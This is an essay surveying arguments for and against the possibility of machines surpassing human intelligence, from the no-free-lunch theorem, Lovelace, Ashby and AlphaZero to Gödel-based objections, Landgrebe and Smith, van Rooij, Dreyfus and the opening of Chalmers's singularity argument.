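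Humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but this proves very little. There are so many possible problems that the same is true of any machine anyone could build, even one vastly more capable than we are. Chess is better evidence for LeCun's view, because it is a definite problem with plenty of structure, we care about it, and machines play it far better than we do. So is echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention and which bats do easily.

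### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Both sides in this dispute appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet also uses. To see how it works, suppose a light has been on three times in a row and you have to predict whether it will be on or off the fourth time. Of the sixteen possible sequences of four, two begin with on, on, on. One ends with on and the other ends with off. If all sixteen are equally likely, either prediction will be right half the time, so having seen the light on three times doesn't help you predict the fourth.

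David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible yes-or-no problem has the same weight, every method of learning, including a brilliant scientist's, is right on average in about 50 per cent of unseen cases, the same as tossing a coin.

The theorem depends on giving every possible problem the same weight, and almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a formula for how rare patterns are. For example, the chance that a random string of ones and zeros can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string is at most 1 in 512. Real-world data, by contrast, usually compress well. The researchers also found that different kinds of real data share a good deal of structure. They took tables of data on airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged them as images, and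 gave them to neural networks designed for recognising pictures. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although the images looked nothing like photographs.

The theorem supports LeCun up to a point. A related version proves that for every learner there is some task that it does badly and another learner does perfectly. No learner can be good at everything, but this limit applies to machines as much as to humans, and it doesn't establish how narrow we are in the world we actually live in. Legg and Hutter point out that it is also no objection to universal intelligence, because their measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

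The theorem does not prevent machines from surpassing us. A machine could do better than people at everything people do, as long as it did worse on other problems, and those could be patternless problems that nobody will ever face.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that AI should specialise. They add that a system with a finite amount of energy would have almost none to spend on each task if it had to learn infinitely many. This would be convincing if every task needed its own separate share of energy, but learning to read helps a person with law, medicine and cooking. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and warn that it can do harm when the tasks conflict. How far a single system can go before a team of specialists would do better is therefore something we have to find out by experiment. Goldblum and colleagues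 observe that a few general designs have gradually replaced many specialised ones in machine learning, which suggests that real tasks have a lot in common. (A general design is not quite the same as a general system, because developers can train a separate copy of the same design for each task.)

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his view that progress should be measured against human intelligence. They say human performance can be a useful reference point early on, but relying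 on it too heavily would limit us to testing machines on human tasks.

They also require any definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They consider *A Definition of AGI* inconsistent, because it calls merely human ability general, and universal intelligence infeasible, because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. The second criticism seems mistaken to me, because Legg and Hutter offer a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing will reach the top of it. The problems with the choice of language and with calculating the score are much more serious.

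Their own proposal also has difficulties. Its definition still depends on humans, since a system has to exceed us at our own tasks to qualify. The other half of the definition refers to useful tasks, and the paper leaves the meaning of "useful" to others. Speed of learning is easy to measure for one skill, but a system might learn chemistry faster than we do and carpentry more slowly, so its overall score would depend on how much we value each. This is the same problem of choosing weights, except that the weights now reflect usefulness instead of simplicity.

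LeCun's scepticism about AGI does not extend to machine superiority. He says there is no such thing as general intelligence, doubts that language models alone will match human abilities, and calls people who predict AGI within a year or two "delusional". But he denies that *humans* are general, which is hardly a reason to think that machines can't surpass us and, if anything, makes us look easier to overtake. The paper he co-wrote makes surpassing people the goal of the whole field and suggests research that might achieve it. His claim that intelligent machines need not want to dominate us would also apply to machines far more capable than we are.

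## The argument that a machine cannot exceed its makers or its training data

People design machines, write their programs and supply the text that many of them learn from. Perhaps the most common popular argument for a human limit on machine intelligence is that a machine therefore can't know or do anything beyond what its makers and teachers know or can do.

The oldest version of this argument comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that a computer does only what we know how to order it to do. François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that nothing has ever designed anything smarter than itself. Today people more often say that a language model learns from human writing and so can at best imitate humans.

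### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Lovelace translated a French article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added her *Notes by the Translator*. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers, because it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

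Turing thought that the evidence Ada Lovelace had gave her no reason to expect a machine to originate anything, but that it didn't prove a machine never could. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

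Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess has, in a sense, all the information needed to play perfectly, but nobody can.

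Surprise is a low standard, though, because a pair of dice can surprise us. Turing's proposal for a learning machine is a better answer to Lovelace. He suggested programming something more like a child's mind than an adult's and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. Programmers would try many such machines and keep the ones that learned best. Turing had taught one a few things himself, although he didn't consider the experiment a real success.

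The programmer of a learning machine tells it what to do, as Lovelace said, but the instruction is to learn. We can know how to write that instruction without knowing what the machine will learn.

### Ashby's selection amplifier

In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" One argument for the existence of God assumes that nothing can contain more design than its maker put into it. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, which reprints some of Ashby's work, he replied that a machine able to use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer gave it, with the rest coming from the environment.

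Ashby explained how this could work in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). He observed that it's easy to produce right answers if we don't mind producing wrong ones too. A child doodling symbols might write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which is true. Ashby calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a code, this equation appears in every cubic centimetre of air more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child would just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2. A child who learns mathematics writes fewer equations, because they reject the false ones. Ashby concluded that getting an answer is essentially a matter of selection, and that a machine could take candidate answers from any random source as long as it selected well among them.

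A critic will object that the machine can select only what its designer made it select. Ashby compared this to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could amplify a man's strength, since levers and pulleys never give out more work than the man puts in. But a stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running, because his muscles only have to get the coal into the furnace and the burning coal supplies the power.

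Selection can also happen in two stages. Someone who needs a plumber might know two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green selects one of two possibilities, which is one bit of information. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can specify what would count as a solution and leave the machine to find one among far more possibilities than the designer could examine.

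Ashby had built a small machine, the Homeostat, with four connected boxes and four needles. It was designed to keep all the needles steady in the middle, and whenever they weren't, it changed its own internal settings until they were. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out which ones would succeed.

He ruled out trying every possibility because it would take too long. His example was a chess position with ten pieces on each side, each able to move to six squares. He calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to consider the next two moves for both players. This seems to be a mistake, because he counted as though all ten pieces moved at every turn. A player moves only one, so there are 60 possible moves a turn and about 13 million sequences, which the machine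 could check in 13 seconds. But his general point is correct, because the same machine would need far longer than the age of the universe to look ten moves ahead for each player.

Ashby's main remedy was to solve a problem in parts. A machine with a thousand dials, each with 100 positions, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, which is far too many to test. But if it can find the right position for each dial separately, it needs at most 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one test a second. Real problems presumably lie between these extremes, so how far a machine can get depends heavily on the problem.

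### Programs that outplayed their programmers

Ashby had a good answer to the claim that a machine can't outplay its designer even in principle, but he had no example of a machine that had done so. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already predicted that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer".

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that he had written a checkers program that learned to play better than he did. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, using features such as how many pieces each side had. Samuel didn't know how much weight each feature deserved, so he had the program adjust the weights as it played. If looking further ahead showed that a position was better or worse than its score suggested, the program changed the weights to make the score more accurate.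 It could beat Samuel after eight or ten hours of play. He was not a strong player, so this was a modest achievement by the standards of checkers, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a program can't be better than its programmer.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out that chess and checkers, unlike tic-tac-toe, had no complete theory, so players have to rely on imperfect judgements about which positions are good. A programmer therefore has no perfect method to copy into the machine, and the machine may find a better method than the programmer's.

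Samuel still chose the features himself. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, began by learning from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played against itself for three days and became far better than any person.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. From a given position, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores what would happen after those moves, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game, training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better. In chess, AlphaZero far surpassed the earlier champion program Stockfish, according to *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024).

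AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, the learning method and a great deal of computing power, but no knowledge of how to play well. It learned that from the results of its games, and the rules alone determine who wins.

### Chollet on designing something smarter than oneself

Chollet's essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argues against Good's idea of machines that design ever better machines. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) quotes Chollet's claim that no intelligent entity we know of "has ever designed anything smarter than itself".

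This is reasonable evidence that the task is hard, but weak evidence that it is impossible. Before 1969, no living thing that we know of had walked on the Moon. Evolution also has no intelligence, yet it produced us. This doesn't contradict Chollet's claim, which is about intelligent designers, but it does rule out a general law that intelligence can come only from greater intelligence.

The blog Morning Coffee calls Chollet's argument circular and replies that the language model Claude Opus is already smarter than its designers in many respects, because few of them could write an essay on Chaucer, pass a law school entrance test and write code better than 95 per cent of software engineers. This is a good answer to people who think a machine can't have more skills than its makers. It is a weaker answer to Chollet, because by his definition a collection of skills is not intelligence.

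He also had a reason beyond the lack of examples. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he objected to treating intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, the way height is a property of a building. He thinks intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, and that improving only the brain won't accomplish much. In the essay, he adds that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation, and mentions feral children, who grow up without human culture and never acquire normal human abilities.

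In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that feral children are poor evidence about what minds in general require. Human children have always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to make them able to develop alone. It doesn't follow that nobody could build a mind that can.

Yudkowsky's best example is Go. People have accumulated knowledge of the game over many generations, and even the most talented person could not expect to beat a professional after reinventing all of it alone. AlphaGo Zero reinvented it alone and became stronger than any professional. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that Go is much simpler than the world, and replies that humanity also had to teach itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". That is true, but humanity took thousands of years and had to test its ideas on the real world, where experiments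 are often slow. His reply works much better against the claim that a machine can't surpass its teachers than against the claim that it can't do so quickly.

People who use Chollet's sentence to argue that machines cannot surpass humans also leave out its context. He was asking whether "the superhuman AIs of the future", which he imagined people developing together over centuries, could create something greater than themselves. He said no, because he thinks such advances come from whole civilisations rather than individual minds. He expected intelligence to keep expanding and become increasingly digital, at a roughly steady pace. One can agree with all of this and still think that machines will surpass us.

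### Can an imitator outdo the people it imitates?

The argument about training data is more serious than the one about makers, because AlphaZero's method doesn't obviously apply to a model that learns by predicting human text. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a program that learns only by copying an expert will also copy the expert's mistakes. For example, if a driving instructor always brakes too late, a perfect imitator will too.

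However, predicting what people write can require abilities the writers don't have. Someone copying out a table of tide times only has to read the numbers off another page. A model that has to predict the next number without that page can do it reliably only by memorising the table or working out the tides.

Language models also lack some human limitations. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compares models with 50 people on a set of memory tasks. The researchers wanted the models to perform like people, but the models got nearly everything right and didn't imitate human performance closely even when told to behave like humans with limited memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes a similar problem for psychologists who use language models to study how people read. Models remember so much more than human readers, both from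 their training and from earlier in the same text, that they predict words differently.

A good memory for text is a narrow advantage, and models have it largely because engineers build them to consult every earlier word of a document at once. A more interesting question is whether a model can make better judgements than any of the people it learned from.

#### Majority votes

Suppose you ask five advisers a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If you follow the majority, you'll be right whenever at least three of them are:

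- Exactly three are right 34.6 per cent of the time.
- Exactly four are right 25.9 per cent of the time.
- All five are right 7.8 per cent of the time.

If five independent advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 68 per cent of the time, so the group is better than any of its members. With 101 such advisers, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all the advisers read the same newspaper and make exactly the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, however many advisers there are. And if five independent advisers are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right even less often, about 32 per cent of the time.

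A language model learns from millions of people and can, in effect, take a vote among them. Suppose that in a chess position, 40 out of 100 players make the best move and the other 60 divide equally among three blunders. A model that copied these proportions would make the best move 40 per cent of the time. But if developers had the model choose its most probable move every time, it would always make the best one. The setting that controls this is called the temperature, and at a low temperature the model nearly always picks its most probable option.

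#### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games, without showing them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

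At a very low temperature, the first two models played at around 1,500 (another part of the paper puts the first nearer 1,450), well above anyone they had learned from. At the normal temperature, the models did not surpass their sources. This is expected because Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that exactly reproduces the average behaviour of a group, with every member contributing equally, can't do better than the group's best member, so the popular argument is correct about perfect imitation.

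Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because its training games were less varied, as they were in the positions the researchers could compare. Random mistakes may explain the gap between a player rated 1,000 and one rated 1,500, but they don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. Players rated 1,500 probably share more of their misunderstandings, which a vote among them can't correct.

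The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a model can never outplay the people it imitates. But 1,500 is an ordinary rating, and the researchers say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

#### Combining what different people know

Real people often share misconceptions, so researchers later looked for other ways models could surpass them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created artificial experts that wrote short texts about an imaginary world. Every person and place in it was fictional, so the models couldn't have learned the answers beforehand.

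When the experts made independent mistakes, a model that learned from 100 of them answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, though each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts. The correct answer was usually the most common one because the wrong answers were spread across many possibilities.

A model can also do well when people have misconceptions about most subjects, as long as they write mainly about what they know. For example, lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model trained on everyone's writing will learn most of its law from lawyers. In one experiment, each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, but the model still answered almost perfectly when there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects. This is probably the most familiar way in which chatbots surpass individuals, since no single person can talk equally well about cryptography,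 international law and Dostoevsky.

Answering a question that none of the experts could answer is harder. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born. A model that has learned both facts might be able to work out the birthplace of the book's author. In the experiment, a simple guessing strategy got 20 per cent of such questions right, and a small language model got 34 per cent right after training on 80,000 similar examples. When the model wrote down the intermediate step first, it got more than 60 per cent right.

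New knowledge can come from combining old facts in this way. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams used existing laws and observations to work out that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. But Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", where a model acquires an ability that was not in its sources.

### Who checks the answers

To discover a new skill, a model has to try things that nobody taught it and keep what works. This is Ashby's method, and reinforcement learning works the same way. A language model trained this way starts with what people know but can also learn things they don't.

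The method needs a way to tell which attempts worked. In chess, the rules determine who won. A computer can run a program to test whether it works, and software can check every step of a formal proof, which is one reason language models have made rapid progress in mathematics. None of these checks requires a person who is as good as the machine.

For many other things, such as political advice or a history of the French Revolution, human opinion is often the only check available. If developers reward the answers that people prefer, the model will learn to produce them. It can still surpass its judges this way, because people can often recognise work that is better than their own. Most readers can tell a good detective novel from a bad one, but very few could write a good one. But once two answers are so good that the judges can't tell which is better, their preferences no longer help the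 model improve. And if the judges all make the same mistake, they will teach it to the model.

A machine might still surpass us in these fields. Reasoning skills it learned from mathematics or programming might carry over to history and politics, although it would be hard for us to tell whether they had.

Some problems also have answers that we could check only very slowly. Ashby hoped to use his amplifier on society, and imagined asking it for an organisation of the economy with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. We can measure all of these, but we would have to wait years to see the effects of each attempt, and people would suffer from the bad ones. Ashby proposed searching in a model of the economy instead. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months because they had an excellent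 model of how planets move. Nobody has a comparably good model of an economy, so a machine would have to build a better one first, and it could test that model only against the real economy.

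## The argument that computation cannot match human thought

A machine that learns from its own attempts can surpass its teachers, but it is still a computer running a program. Some people think no program could do everything a human mind does, so such a machine could never match humans.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of rules a machine could follow will prove every truth of arithmetic. A set of rules is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that a human mind cannot be a machine. His argument goes roughly like this:

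1. A computer applies fixed rules to fixed starting assumptions. The statements of arithmetic it can produce as true are therefore the ones that some formal system, F, can prove.
2. Gödel's method produces a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence".
3. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which is the opposite of G. A consistent F therefore can't prove G.
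4. That is exactly what G asserts, so G is true.
5. We can see that G is true and the machine can't prove it, so we are not that machine.

A programmer could add G to the machine's assumptions, but the result would be a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that adds these sentences automatically, forever, but it would need a finite rule for generating them, so Gödel's method works on it too. He concludes that for any machine we specify, a mind can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

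The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and added that the brain must rely on physical processes no computer can simulate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that, if the argument succeeds, no computer can have the same cognitive abilities as a human, but notes that it has drawn numerous objections.

The best of these objections is to step 4. Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this too. To assert G itself, we have to know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if a person's mathematical reasoning followed some enormously complicated system F, the person might have no way to establish that F was consistent, and therefore no way to see that G was true.

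We do seem to know that simple systems are consistent. Hardly any mathematician doubts that the usual axioms of arithmetic are. But a computer that uses the stronger axioms of set theory can prove their consistency, so knowing it gives us no advantage over machines in general. Our judgement is much less reliable for complicated systems. Lucas himself mentions that the intuitive theory of sets, which seemed like common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction.

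The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. He thought we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. That is a sensible reason to assume we are consistent, but it doesn't show that we are. A machine could also reasonably assume its own consistency without proving it.

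*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* describes a related answer from Turing, who said that the argument assumes a machine that never makes mistakes, and that intelligence doesn't require this. The paper objects that Gödel's limits also apply to machines that use randomness. That may be so, but Lucas's argument also requires humans to be free of those limits.

There is some reason to doubt that we are. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence that reads roughly, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude from this that everyone else is a better thinker than he is.

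Language models make step 1 harder to apply. The computer running a model follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but those rules don't guarantee that the model's sentences are true or even consistent. A model can make a mistake in a proof, detect it and try again, as a student does.

### The mind as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025) that an AI equal or superior to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They are materialists, so they don't claim that the mind contains anything beyond physics.

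Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model of something. We can write good equations for simple systems, and for some very complicated ones. But a brain is what they call a complex system. Its parts depend on each other, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and its behaviour changes with the context and can take new forms. Mathematics, they say, can describe such systems only partially. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a computer model of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates the real weather only in part.

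Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose many people start with £100 each and toss a coin every round. Heads multiplies a player's money by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the group's average wealth should grow by 5 per cent a round, reaching about £265 after twenty rounds. But a typical player, with ten heads and ten tails, will have only about £35, because each head and tail together multiply the money by 0.9. A few lucky players hold most of the money, so the group's average is a very bad guide to what will happen to an individual player.

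This matters for machine learning because a program learns from past examples. Good results on those examples guarantee good results later only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith think human life never meets this condition.

However, the gamble is easy to model, as the calculation above shows, so a non-ergodic process can still be modelled mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this, but say that real complex systems differ because they lack recurring patterns. Most of their argument therefore depends on that claim, which is doubtful as a general description of human behaviour. People often say "good morning" in the morning, and language models can predict text only because it contains an enormous number of patterns. It is unclear how much of our behaviour lacks such patterns.

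Some physicists and philosophers reply to Landgrebe and Smith that the brain is a physical system and a suitable computer can simulate any physical system, so it can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the claim about computers is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good answer to proposals to copy a brain particle by particle.

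They also say that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a person cannot predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a good doctor would presumably diagnose patients about as well as the doctor does, which is all it would need to do to match the doctor.

Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, wrote the most detailed reply to the first edition, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* The paper distinguishes between having no known method for modelling complex systems and there being no possible method. Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind by assuming that some program could always tell whether another will eventually stop, and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility, but Rapaport finds no such proof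 in their book, only evidence that current methods fail.

Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. The need for a great discovery makes something unlikely to happen soon, but not impossible.

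### Learning human behaviour from examples

Another mathematical argument concerns how long learning would take. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no computer could solve large cases.

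Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer with as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses a suitable response at least slightly more often than guessing would. They argue that anyone with a fast method for this could also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. That problem is to decide, from samples of data, whether some short, fast program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

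*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this proof. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that works on any data a computer can generate quickly, including the output of codes designed to have no detectable pattern. Human behaviour is much more orderly than such output. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

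Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would prove that a program can't learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of pictures, although programs have done so since 2012. It would even prove that a program can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Similarly, computer scientists think no fast method can solve every possible timetabling problem, but schools still produce timetables every year.

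According to Neerlandistiek's (2024) report on a talk by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification matters because real learning systems do have built-in assumptions. Image networks, for instance, are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together, which makes learning much faster.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is easy to learn, and nobody else has proved it. To repair the original proof, someone would have to define human behaviour in exact mathematical terms and show that no built-in assumptions could make it learnable. Children provide some evidence that such assumptions can make it learnable, since they learn to behave like the people around them in a few years. But evolution shaped their brains over a very long period, so their example doesn't show that engineers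 could find an equally good starting point.

### Whether builders need a model of the mind

Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. He compares this to arguing that we can't reach the Moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how something works on the inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Two programs can alphabetize the same list of names by different methods. To surpass people, a machine doesn't even have to produce the same results. AlphaZero has no model of a human chess player, and it would have played worse if it had made the moves that people make.

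Engineers also build things that they can't model completely. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems too complex for full mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers. A balloonist needs to know what happens to air when it gets hot, but tracking every molecule wouldn't help. Evolution produced human brains without any model.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a machine in the world needs a reliable model of the world, even if it doesn't need one of the brain, because the world doesn't have fixed rules as chess does. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that takes over complex human work in natural surroundings. But our own predictions are inexact too. A self-driving car is a safer driver than a person if it has fewer serious accidents, even without a mathematical proof that it will never crash. Rapaport goes further and argues that an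 incomplete model is an advantage, because an agent that paid attention to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

### Bodies and societies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that intelligence needs a body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that thinking consists of applying explicit rules to separate facts. Most of us know how close to stand to a stranger, a colleague or a friend without consulting a rule, and would find it very hard to write one that covered both a crowded lift and a funeral. Dreyfus thought this kind of know-how comes from having a body and growing up among other people.

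Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time. Researchers spent decades writing down common-sense rules, with disappointing results. He was less reliable about which tasks need a body. He had been scornful about computer chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. His criticism of explicit rules also applies much less to language models, which pick up patterns from examples. In a 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks avoid some of the old problems, but argued that a network would still require human needs and emotions and a body like ours to learn to make the associations we make.

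Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist, present a current version of the argument in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*. They describe human intelligence as "social, embodied and collective". Babies learn through touch, movement and imitation, and this experience later supports abstract reasoning. No scientist works alone, and groups can outperform even their best members. Language models learn from text, and about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

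The evidence about babies explains how *people* come to reason, but it doesn't show that this is the only way. AlphaZero became very good at chess without a body. Some work, such as plumbing, does call for a body, but engineers can give machines bodies, and how well those bodies work is a question about robotics.

The evidence about groups and the figures on language are better reasons for caution. A model trained on ten languages misses much of what humanity knows, but so does every individual human, and most of us speak far fewer than ten. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are therefore right that we should be careful about concluding that a machine has surpassed humanity from a comparison with one person. Humanity as a whole is a harder standard to meet, but that does not show that no machine could meet it.

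They also call the comparison between AI and human intelligence a category error. If the two can't be compared, nobody can say either that machines will surpass us or that we will stay ahead of them.

If we compare machines with societies, it seems fair to let the machines work together too. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say that AI systems do not cooperate and that they process information in isolation. But developers can connect several copies of a model so that one writes a computer program, another looks for mistakes and a third tests the corrections. The copies cooperate in the sense of dividing up work and correcting each other, though probably not if cooperation requires friendship or a shared sense of right and wrong. Dividing up work and correcting each other also seem to explain why a team can design an airliner and one person can't.

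A thousand copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same training, so they are not much like a thousand people. Developers can reduce this problem by combining different models or giving each copy different information, but we would have to test such groups against human ones to find out how much this helps.

### Being different and being inferior

Even if Lucas was right about Gödel's theorem, it wouldn't follow that machines can't surpass us. He wrote that he was not discussing "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". He accepted that machines could do better than people in nearly every respect, and called the question they can't answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He even allowed that someone might build a system so complex that it answered the Gödel question correctly. Lucas would have called this system a mind and not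 a machine, but that distinction would hardly reassure people who worry about being overtaken.

Dreyfus's later argument is also about resemblance, since he was asking what a network needs to make *human-like* associations. The theorem of van Rooij and her colleagues concerns programs that learn from examples of human behaviour to act as people do. It doesn't cover a program that learns from the results of its own actions, as AlphaGo Zero did. These arguments count against machine superiority only if an intelligent thing has to resemble a human, and none of them gives a reason to believe that.

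Landgrebe and Smith claim that machines can't surpass humans. Part of their argument would apply even to machines unlike the brain, since every machine would be limited if no learned model could stay reliable when circumstances change. They predict that machines will fail when test designers keep introducing new problems that are absent from the training data.

Landgrebe and Smith cite two tests of software engineering as evidence. Leading models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, but only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it came out in 2025 with code that the models were less likely to have seen. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test is also deliberately harder, which explains some of the difference. We also can't infer from the 2025 scores what later models can do, let alone what no model will ever do. A better test of their prediction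 would give new problems to each successive model and the same problems to people, who also do worse when things change.

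## Whether human intelligence is near the upper limit

If human intelligence were close to the highest level possible, machines could equal us and perhaps do slightly better at a few things, but they would get no further. Anyone who expects machines to far surpass us needs some reason to think that much higher intelligence is possible.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines into an explicit argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives three premises:

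1. **Equivalence.** There will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. **Extension.** If there are, there will soon be machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. **Amplification.** If there are machines like that, there will soon be others at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He adds the condition that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines, stops people or machines from using their abilities. He allows centuries for machines to match human intelligence and decades for each later step.

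We assume the equivalence premise here. Chalmers's simplest reason for it is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too.

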